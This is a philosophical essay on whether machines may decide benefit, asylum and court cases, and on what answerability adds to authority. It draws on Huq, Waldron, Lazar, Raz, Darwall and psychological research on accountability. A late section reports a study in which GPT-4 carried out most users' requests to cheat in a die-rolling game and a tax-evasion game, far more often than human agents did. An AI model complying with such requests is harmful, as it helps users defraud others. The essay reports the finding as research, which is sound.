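A machine judge might let people ask how it would rule before they act, which human judges usually don't allow. Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, imagines a country whose "Judge.AI" gives such advisory opinions as well as deciding cases. These opinions would help people plan around the law.

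In *AI, work and ‘outcome-thinking’*, Susskind extends the argument to professional work in general. He tells professionals that their clients don't want them, only the outcomes they bring, and that people who insist on a trusted human adviser confuse means with ends. The Publishers Weekly review of his later book, *How to Think About AI*, says he contrasts outcome-thinkers such as Henry Kissinger with process-thinkers such as Noam Chomsky, who are more interested in how AI works.

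This is convincing for a client who wants a valid will, but it is harder to say what outcome a benefit claimant wants. Susskind describes the outcome of a court case as a binding decision. Someone who values answerability could describe it as a binding decision that somebody will defend, and a machine that can't defend its decisions would then fail to deliver that outcome. So distinguishing process from outcome doesn't settle what the claimant has reason to want.

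### Why answerable judges disagree

Judges who answer for every decision can still decide badly. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Jaya Ramji-Nogales and colleagues, examined asylum cases that were assigned to judges at random. Among Colombians who applied in Miami, one judge admitted 5% and another admitted 88%. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein cite these figures in *Noise* (2021).

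Because cases were assigned at random, the two judges should have had much the same mix of applicants. So for at least 83 in every 100 applicants, the result depended on which of the two judges they got. If each applicant either qualified or didn't, one judge or the other would have decided each of those 83 cases wrongly. Their error rates therefore add up to at least 83%, so at least one of them got more than 40% of cases wrong, though the figures don't show which.

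Kahneman and his co-authors call this kind of unwanted variation noise, and they distinguish it from bias, a tendency to err in one direction. They describe an experiment in which 208 American judges sentenced the same 16 imaginary offenders. The average sentence was seven years, but two randomly chosen judges typically differed by almost four. Some judges were harsher overall, and judges also disagreed about which offenders deserved the harsher sentences.

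Asylum judges have to give reasons, and applicants can appeal, but this doesn't make the judges' decisions more consistent, probably mainly because they answer for one case at a time. One judge may refuse a woman because she changed the date of an attack between interviews, while another accepts a woman who did the same, on the grounds that frightened people often misremember dates. Either judge can defend the decision, and an appeal court that didn't see the applicant give evidence will usually hesitate to overrule a judge about whether she was honest. Neither judge's reasons show that a colleague would have decided the other way.

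To discover noise, someone has to compare hundreds of decisions or give several judges the same file. A court administrator could do this and then ask the 5% judge to explain the pattern. Noise is therefore an argument against holding judges to account only case by case, but not against holding them to account at all.

Machines can remove noise without removing error. A program that refused every asylum applicant would be consistent. A benefits program that wrongly assessed intermittent illnesses would refuse everyone who had one, every time they applied, but a claimant who reapplied to a noisy office might get a better official.

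### Huq's search for a right to a human decision

European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions that a machine makes alone. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Huq asks what could justify such a right. He focuses on decisions that governments make in large numbers and have good records of, such as those on welfare claims and bail. Humans already have a part in every machine decision because they design the machines, so he takes the right to mean that a human must look at the case after the machine has decided it.

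He considers accuracy first. The law guarantees people a process that doesn't make too many errors, not a correct decision, and he thinks machines often make fewer errors than people at tasks both can do. One study he cites estimated that if a machine chose whom to release in domestic violence cases, repeat offending could fall from 20% to 10%. His evidence is now old, and most of it concerns predictions of this kind, which some researchers think are unsound.

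A second possible ground is that people want to take part in decisions about them and to offer reasons. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost a chance at housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. She was cleared only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq replies that human review can also add errors. After the Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, and in some places almost doubled. Probation officers who overrode a risk score made the predictions less accurate overall. He expects that if only people who lost could ask for a review, the wealthy and well-informed would ask most often, and some undeserving people would win. He adds that it can be humiliating to have a powerful stranger examine your failings, and that nobody can have a right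 to mercy.

Another argument for human decisions is that the state may be obliged to have reasons when it acts against people, and to treat each of them as an individual. Huq points out that governments do many things without giving reasons, and that a machine's designers built reasons into it when they chose its aims and data. On individual treatment, he gives the example of a laptop whose screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. From outside the room, you can reasonably guess that the screen is blue, but a friend who walks past sees that it is, and would have noticed if it weren't. Only evidence like your friend's can deter people from doing wrong, because statistics about a group would count against its members however they behaved. But predictions don't need such evidence, and machines can use it too.

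Finally, Huq considers effects on society. If machines make decisions cheaper, a government may use its powers more often. Officials may also trust machines too much, and organisations that already have a lot of power may gain more. Huq takes these worries seriously but doubts that individuals could do much about them by each invoking a right to a human decision. He thinks audits and limits on powerful organisations are more promising.

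He tentatively proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a human one. At a minimum, the machine must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual standards. He excludes decisions with an ethical element, which he did not expect machines to be able to make in the foreseeable future.

Huq's argument against human review is weakest in Taylor's own case. She needed someone to correct a plain mistake about her, which is much easier than second-guessing a prediction, as the probation officers were doing. Because he excludes ethical decisions, his argument also doesn't cover many disability claims, where someone has to decide how much hardship is enough. People can enforce a right in court only if somebody appears there to defend the machine, so his proposal still needs people to answer for the system, though not for each decision.

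### Could a responsibility gap be a good thing?

Some philosophers go further and argue that it can be better if nobody is responsible. Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) imagine a government choosing between officials and an AI system to decide who receives a new benefit. Both would make the same errors equally often, but nobody would be fully responsible for the AI's. Mainz and colleagues think the government has at least one reason to choose the AI, since fewer people would become responsible for wrongdoing, though most people would choose the officials.

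This is bad for the officials partly because it leads to blame, guilt and punishment. Mainz and colleagues think it is also bad in itself. They ask you to imagine that your daughter Anna is in hospital after a fight with someone called Dora. One of them attacked the other, who only defended herself. Even if nobody will ever find out who the attacker was, you would hope it wasn't Anna.

One objection is that officials would also lose the good of being responsible for right decisions. Mainz and colleagues reply with an example in which officials get only four in ten decisions right. If responsibility for a right decision is worth +10 and for a wrong one −10, the officials average 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2 per decision, compared with 0 for the AI. But officials who get nine in ten right would average +8, which favours keeping them.

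Mainz and colleagues also argue that the badness of being responsible for a wrong decision may be greater than the goodness of being responsible for a right one. If it is *k* times as great, the balance favours the AI only when officials are right less than *k*/(*k* + 1) of the time. If officials are right nine times in ten, *k* would have to be more than nine for the balance to favour the AI.

Mainz and colleagues also say little about the people affected by the decisions. In another of their cases, two racist recruiters reject black applicants, one with pleasure and the other out of habit. Mainz and colleagues think that replacing the recruiters with an AI would be good partly because it would improve the recruiters' own lives. That may be true, but if the AI rejected exactly the same applicants, those applicants would be no better off and would have lost the two people they could confront.

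In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), John Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome because they can ease the burden of choosing. A choice is tragic if two obligations conflict and whoever chooses must sacrifice one. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it will fail one of them whatever she does, and she may wonder for years whether she chose rightly. People cope by pretending there was no real conflict, by handing the choice to someone else, or by making the choice and living with it. Handing the choice to another person usually burdens that person, but Danaher thinks a machine could make it without burdening anyone as much.

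Susienka would say that someone ought to feel the weight of such a decision. Even if she is wrong, the hospital may not need a machine, because it could publish a rule in advance or draw lots. The people who wrote the rule would have had time to think and could explain it to both families. Most benefit refusals aren't tragic anyway, because an official who refuses an ineligible applicant breaks no obligation to that person.

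### How many errors is an answer worth?

An example with invented numbers can be used to compare how much error each view would accept to have an answerable decider. Of every 1,000 claimants, 600 qualify. Officials wrongly refuse 60 of them and correctly refuse the 400 who don't qualify. A machine also refuses those 400, but nobody can answer for its refusals. How few of the 600 must the machine wrongly refuse before the agency should prefer it?

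If only wrongful refusals matter, the machine is better than the officials if it wrongly refuses 59 people or fewer, and at 60 it is still preferable if it costs less. For someone who values answerability, the machine also harms everyone it refuses, because they have nobody to question. Let *r* be the size of this harm as a fraction of the harm of a wrongful refusal. If the machine wrongly refuses *M* people, it is better than the officials when *M* + *r*(400 + *M*) is less than 60.

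| What counts as a harm, besides a wrongful refusal | The machine is better if it wrongly refuses |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 59 or fewer |
| Having nobody to question, at 1% of a wrongful refusal | 55 or fewer |
| Having nobody to question, at 5% | 38 or fewer |
| Having nobody to question, at 15% or more | No number is low enough |
| Having nobody to sanction for a wrongful refusal, at 20% | 49 or fewer |
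| An official's being responsible for a wrongful refusal, at 10% | 65 or fewer |

A small change in the value placed on getting an answer greatly changes the result, because most of the people who want an answer were correctly refused. At 15%, even a perfect machine would be worse than the officials. The demand for someone to sanction is easier to outweigh, because it matters mainly to people who were wrongly refused. The last row follows Mainz and colleagues and ignores the good of being responsible for right decisions. On those assumptions, the agency should accept a few more wrongful refusals to spare its officials, which is hard to defend to the additional people wrongly refused.

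The agency has a duty to pay people who qualify as well as a duty to answer for its decisions, so its error rates matter even though some people will object that a duty to answer isn't something to trade against them. It is very hard to believe that the agency should keep officials who would wrongly refuse 60 people if a machine would wrongly refuse only one. That would leave 59 more people without money they are legally owed so that others can question whoever refused them.

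### What appeal and compensation can replace

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps: what is the problem?* (2022), Peter Königs considers two reasons why responsibility gaps might be bad, that they have bad consequences and that they make it impossible to fight a war justly, and finds neither convincing. Mainz and colleagues list four reasons for wanting to know who is responsible for an error: to punish them, to prevent more errors, to provide redress, and to explain the error to its victims. An agency could try to achieve these aims by offering appeals and compensation, even if the decider can't be held to account.

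Redress is the easiest, because a tribunal can grant the benefit and the agency can pay what it owes, plus something extra for the delay, without anyone having to prove fault. New Zealand has run a no-fault scheme for accidental injuries since 1974, and injured people there generally can't sue for compensation. The country also has a commissioner who investigates complaints about medical care, which suggests that people still want to know what went wrong after they are paid. Payment can also come too late. A claimant who wins after a year may already have lost her home, so the agency would do better to pay her while she waits.

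On appeal, a tribunal can tell a claimant whether she qualifies and why, although it may never learn why the machine refused her. For most claimants, the tribunal's explanation is probably more useful than the reasons for the machine's refusal.

Whether appeals prevent further errors depends on who appeals. If officials wrongly refuse 60 people and half of them win on appeal, 30 are left without their money. A machine might wrongly refuse only 40, but if its refusals are so hard to understand that only a quarter of those people appeal and win, 30 are also left without their money. So an agency should compare error rates after appeals, not before. It should also have people review a random sample of refusals, because claimants who never appeal can't alert it to its mistakes.

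Appeals and compensation do not punish anyone for a refusal, though having to pay for errors would give the agency a reason to avoid them. Honest mistakes need no further response. But if a manager knew that the machine was failing and kept using it, paying the victims from public funds would not be enough, and someone would need the power to find out what she knew and to discipline her.

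## Whether answerability gives authority or only limits it

Suppose the woman who lost her benefit claim shows her file to a retired benefits official who lives next door, and he tells her that he would have refused her too. He defends his reasons well, would change his mind if she found a mistake, and has to face her every morning. He may be more answerable to her than the official at the agency is. Yet his opinion doesn't decide her claim, and if the agency grants it, the agency must pay her even if he disagrees.

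Being able to answer for a decision doesn't give anyone the right to make it. An official who can defend a refusal, has something to lose and takes the claimant seriously must still get his authority from something else. Answerability could be a condition of having that authority, or only one reason for giving it to him rather than to a machine.

### Whose business it is

On the usual view, authority comes first and the duty to answer follows from it. Waldron (2014), in *Accountability*, explains why with the example of an estate agent hired to find a client a house. The agent is doing the client's business, so he owes her an account, in terms she can understand, of what he is doing with her money and in her name. He owes it even if she trusts him completely and would never dismiss him. She may judge him by any standard she likes. Waldron calls this agent-accountability and distinguishes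 it from forensic accountability, in which a court has to judge someone by standards that already exist.

He thinks that officials in a democracy have the same relationship to the public as the estate agent has to his client. A king who saw the realm as his property might have sent a sheriff to look after the people there, and the sheriff would have answered to the king for how he treated them. A modern official might have the same powers as the sheriff, but he answers to the public because he is doing the public's business. What an official may do and whom he must answer to are therefore separate questions.

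A duty to answer to someone, as an estate agent answers to a client, is usually a sign that one's authority comes from somebody else. The client doesn't have to explain to the agent why she dislikes a house because, as Waldron says, she has the real authority and the agent is only acting for her. If civil servants answer to ministers, ministers to parliament and parliament to voters, the chain ends with the voters, who have nobody above them to answer to.

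This makes the claimant's position slightly awkward, because the official decides about her but acts for everyone. Waldron says that a public medical service can't make itself accountable by giving patients feedback cards, since it owes an account to everyone in whose name it acts. But he also holds that a government is in a sense accountable to each person for respecting her rights. If the claimant has a legal right to the benefit, she can demand an account on her own behalf as well as the public's.

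### Authority that nobody can check

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) asks three questions about anyone who has power over others: what they use it for, how they use it, and whether they are the right people to have it. A wise and kindly dictator uses power for good ends, but his subjects still have reason to overthrow him because he is a dictator. Lazar thinks the right to govern comes from the governed, who use democratic processes to authorise some people to exercise power over them. He rejects the view that competence gives someone this right.

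Lazar argues that those who govern have authority only if reasonably competent citizens can tell whether they have it and are using it properly. This makes explanation a condition of authority as well as a duty that follows from it. In his example, a town uses a computer to pick 100 litter constables at random, tells only the constables and keeps no record. One of them orders you to pick up litter that you didn't drop. If she had authority, her order would give you a reason to obey, but she can't show that she has any. Lazar concludes that the town tried to give her authority and failed.

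The constable example supports only part of what Lazar wants to show. A badge and a public register would solve the problem even if the constable never explained why she had picked on you. Lazar argues separately for access to the reasons behind decisions. He imagines someone who bases every decision on a horoscope and happens to do very well. She is less self-determining than a person who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. In the same way, Lazar thinks, a community governs itself less if it has no idea why the people acting in its name decide as they do. This seems right, but self-government is a matter of degree, so the argument shows that unexplained decisions weaken a government's authority, not that they remove it.

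Lazar thinks officials owe explanations mainly to the political community, and that explaining a system of decisions may be as good as explaining each one. If someone without authority correctly refuses a claimant, the claimant often has no valid complaint, though everyone else does. But Lazar's standards for using power properly also include letting people see the evidence against them and defend themselves. Claimants need these protections most before anyone knows whether the refusal is correct.

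On this view, an agency could use a machine without explaining its inner workings, but it would have to show which rules the machine applied, what evidence it used, whether it treated like cases alike, and who was responsible for deploying it. Lazar's later lecture, *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), is more pessimistic about the most powerful AI systems, which it calls "deeply, fundamentally inscrutable". The two positions are compatible if a system that only sorts benefit claims is much easier to check than one that can do almost anything.

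Critics say accuracy matters more than explanation when the stakes are high, since most patients would choose a treatment that works better over one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that medicine is unusual because researchers can test treatments in trials and patients have good reason to trust doctors whose interests match their own. An agency that is trying to cut spending doesn't share the claimant's interests, so she has less reason to trust that it is accurate.

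### Authority as a service

Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, starts from the person who has to obey. How could it be right for her to subject her will to someone else's? His answer, the service conception, has two main conditions:

1. She would act better on the reasons that already apply to her by following the authority than by following her own judgment. Raz calls this the normal justification thesis.
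2. The matter is one on which acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for herself. This is the independence condition.

Suppose a food agency bans a wild mushroom that a forager believes is safe. She already has reason not to poison her family, and the agency's scientists know more about mushrooms than she does, so she will do better by obeying the ban. She shouldn't weigh the ban against the mushroom's taste. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) describes Raz's idea that an authoritative instruction combines a reason to do something with a reason to disregard the reasons against it.

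Neither condition requires an authority to answer for its decisions. The claimant has reason not to take money meant for people who qualify, and she may be a poor judge of her own case. If a machine decided claims very accurately, she might do better by accepting its findings than by relying on her own view. The machine could then have a better claim to authority over her than a careless official who was willing to discuss his refusal.

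Answerability might still matter because of a further condition in Raz's theory. According to Placani (2021), who criticises the theory on this point, it requires that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. Questioning the decider is one way to form such beliefs, but it isn't always the best. The two Miami asylum judges with very different admission rates could each have defended their decisions, but an applicant would have learned more about the judges from those rates than from their reasons.

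A more serious objection is that the service conception leaves out any special connection between rulers and the people they rule. If Norway's benefits agency judged disability more accurately than the agency in a claimant's own country, it wouldn't gain the right to settle her claim. Raz considers whether consent, or a person's identification with her community, could supply the connection. He could also reply that an agency with no power to pay her can't do her much good. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that the theory still can't explain democratic authority, partly because it can't show why a democratic decision might bind people independently of its results. The objection is a good one, but it does little to show that answerability gives authority, because Norway's agency lacks authorisation and would still lack it if its officials explained their decision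 to the claimant.

### The sergeant and the private

Darwall thinks Raz offers the wrong kind of reason for authority. A financial expert may know how much you should save for your retirement, and you may do much better if you treat her word as final. But she has no standing to order you to save, and you don't wrong her if you spend the money on a holiday. In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, Darwall accepts that a legitimate order replaces other reasons, but says it does so because genuine authority makes people accountable for complying.

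He defines authority and responsibility through each other. One person has authority over another only if the second has reason to comply with the first's valid demands *and* is responsible to the first for doing so. The second is responsible to the first only if the first has the authority to make such demands.

This definition makes the person under authority answerable to the person who holds it, which is the reverse of the link that an argument from answerability to authority needs. When a sergeant orders a private to do ten push-ups, the private has to answer to the sergeant. Nothing in the definition makes the sergeant answer to the private, or the official answer to the claimant.

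According to Darwall, the sergeant may warn the private that she will put him in detention if he disobeys, but the same threat from someone with no right to give him orders would be coercion. Darwall argues that to rely on this difference, she has to assume that the private can accept her authority for himself and hold himself to the order. Darwall concludes that genuine authority must be justifiable to the people under it, as equals who can make claims on each other.

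This justification needn't come from whatever settles the matter. A traffic light settles who crosses a junction first, but it can't make a demand in Darwall's sense, because only someone who can take part in mutual accountability can do that. Drivers must still stop because the demand comes from the legislature. A benefits machine could work the same way. Its finding would settle a claim because the legislature had authorised this, and people would have to justify the arrangement to the claimant.

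### Voters

Voters have a great deal of authority but don't have to answer for how they use it, which counts against the view that authority requires an answerable decider. They can elect a government that has promised to cut disability benefits, and a claimant can question the minister about the cut but not the millions who voted for it. Ferejohn (2007), in *Accountability in a Global Context*, describes political accountability as a power to punish an agent, for example by removing its leaders. Voters can use this power without explaining themselves, whereas legal accountability requires judges to give public reasons.

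In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that voters should have to answer for their votes. A vote is power over other people, he reasoned, so the voter holds it in trust and should use it in public view. He expected people to vote out of greed, spite or class interest more readily in secret, and thought that merely having to account for a vote would encourage them to cast one they could defend. He allowed secrecy where landlords or employers could punish people for their votes, but thought this danger had largely passed in Britain. Parliament disagreed and introduced the secret ballot in 1872.

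Mill was right that a vote is power over others, and his argument is strongest where some people live under laws they can't vote on, as women and most working men did in his day. But when almost every adult has a vote, the people demanding an account from a voter have the same power over her as she has over them. They also include her employer, her landlord and her husband, so although a public vote would be easier to question, it might no longer reflect her own choice. Waldron, who wants close scrutiny of officials, says that citizens are not permitted to subject each other to it.

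A voter's equal share in governing the community justifies her authority. *What Will You Tell Them When They Ask You?* (2026) describes ordinary citizens' formal unaccountability as part of what makes a government democratic, both in classical Athens and today. Athenian officials, many of them chosen by lot, had to submit to an audit when they left office, but citizens who voted in the assembly did not. Some indirect answerability remains, because the politicians whom voters choose must explain themselves and the losing side can try again at the next election. Voters also argue with each other before they vote, and anyone who wants to persuade a neighbour has to give reasons.

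### Jurors

Jurors' silence is harder to defend because they decide about one named person. A Belgian jury convicted Richard Taxquet of murdering the politician André Cools. It answered yes to four short questions about him and gave no reasons. In *Taxquet v Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights held that a fair trial doesn't require jurors to give reasons, but that the accused and the public must be able to understand the verdict. Clear directions from the judge, precise questions and a right of appeal can help them do so. Taxquet won because the questions were too vague to show him why the jury had found him guilty, and he could appeal only on points of law.

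The court let jurors stay silent but required the rest of the trial to make up for their silence. English law goes further and normally makes it a crime for jurors to reveal what they said to each other. The reason for protecting jurors goes back at least to 1670, when a London court fined the jurors who had refused to convict the Quaker William Penn and jailed those who wouldn't pay. One of them, Edward Bushel, won his release when a higher court ruled that a judge can't punish jurors for their verdict. If jurors had needed to satisfy the judge, the jury would have had no authority of its own.

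Jurors get their authority from the law, and the usual justification is that people should be judged by ordinary citizens who are independent of the government and might one day be on trial themselves. Jurors do have to answer to each other for their views. A juror who wants to convict usually has to persuade others who disagree, so she must give reasons and listen to objections. The defendant never hears these discussions, but they may protect him better than a short written justification that the jury produced after voting.

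### A judge nobody could sue

In 1971 a mother in Indiana asked a judge, Harold Stump, to let doctors sterilise her 15-year-old daughter, whom she described as "somewhat retarded". He approved the request the same day. He held no hearing, appointed nobody to represent the girl, and didn't tell her. She went into hospital believing she was having her appendix removed. She learned the truth only after she married and found she couldn't have children, and she then sued Stump. In *Stump v Sparkman* (1978), the United States Supreme Court ruled by five votes to three that he was immune. A judge is not liable for damages for his judicial acts, even malicious ones, unless he clearly had no jurisdiction at all.

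The court wanted judges to decide without fearing that every disappointed litigant would sue them. Ferejohn (1999), in *Accountability and Authority*, similarly says that we may want judges to be accountable to someone so that they aren't corrupt or partisan, but not so that their decisions follow popular opinion. Waldron lists federal judges among the officials who aren't accountable to the public as its agents, though he notes that their written opinions may help people hold them accountable.

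A judge's authority comes from the law that created his office, and a judge who can't be sued can still answer for his decisions in other ways. He normally has to hear both sides and give reasons that a higher court can examine. Stump's procedure made these safeguards useless, because the girl couldn't appeal against an order she didn't know about. Justice Lewis Powell argued in his dissent that the case for immunity depends on people having other remedies, and that a judge who prevents them from using those remedies shouldn't be immune.

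Powell's argument is persuasive, and it supports treating answerability as a limit on authority. Stump held the office and could explain himself, but he abused the office by making an irreversible decision in a way that left the girl unable to question it.

### Choosing for oneself

An adult who refuses a blood transfusion doesn't have to tell the doctor why, even if she may die without it. English courts have held that a competent adult may refuse treatment for a bad reason or for no reason at all. She has this authority because it is her body and her life. Darwall says that a person has a moral liberty to do whatever others have no authority to demand that she not do. Lazar similarly says that if someone loves you and you don't love them back, you have power over them, but whom you love is entirely up to you. Raz's independence condition also protects some choices of this kind. It may matter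 more that you choose your own husband than that you get the better one an expert might pick.

Even here, doctors who doubt that a patient is competent can check whether she understands what will happen without the transfusion and can weigh that information. They are checking whether the choice is really hers, and she doesn't have to defend it. A patient who understood everything and then consulted her horoscope would still have the right to refuse. She could also let a machine decide for her, whereas the official can't hand over the claimant's case on his own initiative, because the authority to decide it isn't his to give away.

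A patient becomes answerable when her choices affect other people. A mother who refuses a transfusion for her child has to answer to doctors and perhaps to a court, even if her reasons are the same ones she gave for refusing her own.

### How much answerability can support

Someone who thinks authority requires answerability could reply that voters, jurors, judges and patients are all *able* to answer for their decisions, even if nobody can make them. If authority requires only that ability, a machine without it could not have authority.

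The ability matters where people use it. Jurors who couldn't respond to reasons would be unable to deliberate, and a patient who couldn't weigh information would not really be choosing. But a legislature can give legal force to the result of a process that lacks it. Cities sometimes allocate school places by lottery. There is no way for a lottery to give a losing child a reason, but the city has to answer for using one. Lotteries are fair mainly when there is no good reason to prefer one child to another, and benefit claims are different because the law says who qualifies. A machine that decides benefit claims therefore has to follow the relevant reasons much better than a lottery does, and someone has to be able to check that it does. This doesn't show that the machine must be able to answer.

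Answerability is therefore not sufficient for authority, as the example of the retired neighbour shows, and not every decider has to be answerable to the person affected. But the claim is strong for people who exercise power on behalf of others, as officials do. They need some arrangement by which someone can explain their decisions and change them. Waldron adds that those in the middle of a chain of accountability have a duty to the public to hold the people below them to account. The head of an agency that uses a machine would still have this duty. If she can't get a truthful explanation from the machine, she has to test it and review its decisions, much as a minister must answer for officials she has never met.

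An official's ability to answer for a decision is one reason among several for a legislature to choose him over a machine. It counts most when he has wide discretion and a later reviewer would struggle to reconstruct what mattered, such as when he judges whether an asylum seeker is telling the truth. It counts much less when he only checks how long a claimant has lived in the country, because anyone with the records can explain and correct the result. In either case, he has the authority to decide only if the legislature grants it.

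## What happens when people are made to answer for decisions

Psychologists have tested for about fifty years whether people decide better when they expect to answer for their decisions. The results depend a good deal on what sort of questions people expect and when they learn they will be asked.

### When expecting questions helps

In 1983 the psychologist Philip Tetlock published an experiment in which people read evidence from a murder case and judged how likely the defendant was to be guilty. People who read the incriminating evidence first thought he was more likely to be guilty than people who read it last, which suggests that they had made up their minds early. The order made no difference to people who were told before reading that they would have to justify their judgment, but it did affect people who were told only afterward. The warning therefore seems to have worked by changing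 how people read the evidence.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research up to that point. They concluded that people are most likely to examine their own reasoning critically when they learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience

- whose views they don't know,
- that wants an accurate judgment,
- that cares more about how they reach it than about a particular outcome,
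- that is reasonably well informed, and
- that has a legitimate reason to ask.

If people know what the people they answer to think, the easiest thing is to agree. If they have already committed themselves, they tend to focus on defending what they did. They may also change what they say without changing what they think, as a minister did when he defended Robodebt in public despite his private doubts.

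Extra effort helps only with mistakes that come from too little effort. If a doctor has never learned to account for a disease's rarity when reading a test result, knowing that a supervisor will question her won't teach her how. Expecting questions can even make a mistake worse if the wrong choice is easier to defend. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, cite experiments in which accountable people were more easily distracted by details that carried almost no information. Similarly, an official might give weight to every stray remark in a claimant's file because any remark he ignored could come up at the tribunal.

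It also matters whether people must answer for how they decided or for how things turned out. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews experiments in which people who had to explain their procedure were less inclined to keep investing in a failing project and judged probabilities better. One explanation is that answering for outcomes makes people anxious without helping them see what to do differently. It can also tempt them to cheat. Tetlock and Mellers describe division managers at Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose each year, so they shifted shipment dates to make earnings rise. In one experiment, however, answering for outcomes worked better than answering for procedure on tasks that called for an overall impression instead of step-by-step analysis.

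Patil and colleagues doubt that these results carry over to real organisations. Experimenters usually left people guessing what the audience would count as a good procedure, so the safest course was to think the problem through. In an office, people know which procedures their managers like and can protect themselves by following them, even if the procedures are bad. The experimenters may also have been kinder to people who answered for their procedure than to people who answered for outcomes. They typically invited the first group to an interview, as if their views mattered, but sometimes offered the second group only a bonus for good results.

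Aleksovska and colleagues (2019), in *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, summarise 266 experiments and report that accountability has many good effects on how individuals decide and behave. Tetlock, however, says in an interview published by Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. The two views are easier to reconcile if experimenters have mostly studied the less common forms that improve judgment.

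Two experiments with people who make such judgments for a living found both benefits and drawbacks to accountability. In *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*, professional regulators assessed a case with conflicting and incomplete information. Those who expected to justify themselves took longer, remembered the facts better and were not swayed by whatever they had read last. In *Do the Right Thing* (1999), advertising agency staff took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to stress information that their own constituencies would find acceptable, even if other information was more accurate.

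The official who refused the benefit is probably more like the advertising staff, because he knows what his superiors want. Tetlock and Mellers explain how this can change the kind of errors he makes without reducing them. Some files are so ambiguous that nobody can tell whether the claimant qualifies, and the official has to decide how much evidence is enough. Suppose auditors investigate every payment that turns out to be mistaken, but nobody examines a refusal unless the claimant appeals. He can stay out of trouble by refusing whenever he is unsure. He will be no better at telling who qualifies, and claimants will bear more of the harm from his errors. If he also had to explain a random sample of refusals, he would have a reason to worry about mistaken refusals as well as mistaken payments.

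### Answering for a machine's mistakes

An official who signs a machine's recommendation has a different task, noticing when the machine is wrong. Skitka, in *Automation*, describes how badly people can do this. Students in a simplified flight simulator had to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew the aid sometimes made mistakes and the gauges never did.

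Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Overall, however, they responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it.

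Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick then tested whether answerability would help, in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). They told some students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their responses missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions. Those who had to answer for speed, or for keeping the symbol on its target, showed no such improvement. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a smaller experiment in which 52 students identified targets in simulated combat. A less reliable aid led to more errors, but not among students held accountable.

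These results support making officials answer for what they sign, provided they are asked about accuracy. Officials whose agency mainly asks how many claims they closed this week are unlikely to catch many of the machine's errors.

The results for professionals are less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested the same idea with airline pilots and found that holding them accountable had no significant effect. But pilots who said they already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Perhaps pilots expect to answer for everything they do, so an experimenter's announcement adds little. Careful pilots may also be more likely to describe themselves as accountable, in which case feeling accountable may not be the cause of their care.

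### Giving the orders to a machine

So far, the person under scrutiny has been the one who checks the decision. Someone also has to set the machine's goal, and *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) examines how people behave in that role.

Participants saw the results of ten die rolls and earned as many cents for each roll as the number reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine do it, and the researchers varied how they instructed it. One group wrote down which number the machine should report for each roll. Another chose whether it would learn from a set of past reports that was honest, partly dishonest or all sixes. A third set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

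| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number | About 75% |
| Chose the machine's training data | About 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | About 15% |

The pattern was almost the same in a second experiment, in which people could choose whether to use the machine. Köbis and colleagues think people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest, or being seen that way, and that a vague instruction lets them profit without telling the machine to lie. The researchers counted every dial setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating, so the figure for the dial includes many people who had asked for a compromise. Still, the results held when the researchers changed the labels on the dial.

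In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, people who wrote instructions in their own words did not clearly ask machines to cheat more than they asked other people to, but the language model GPT-4 complied more often than human agents did. Human agents carried out 42% of the requests to cheat fully, although they earned a bonus for complying, while GPT-4 carried out 93%. In a game about evading tax, the figures were 26% and 61%. The models tested are now old, and a newer one might refuse more often. The most effective safeguard was for the user's own instructions to ban cheating explicitly.

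The experiments did not vary whether people would have to explain their instructions, so they can't show that answerability would have kept people honest. They do suggest that an agency should question whoever gives a machine its instructions. A manager who wants to cut spending on benefits would have to tell her officials to turn away people who qualify, and some of them would refuse or complain. She could get the same result from a machine by asking it to minimise overpayments, and the official who signs the refusals may never learn what the manager asked for. If she had to write down the machine's goal and defend it in public, she could take less comfort in a vague instruction.

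### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the person nearest to an automated system can protect it the way the crumpling front of a car protects the people inside. When something goes wrong, people blame an operator who had only limited control, and the technology and its makers keep their reputations.

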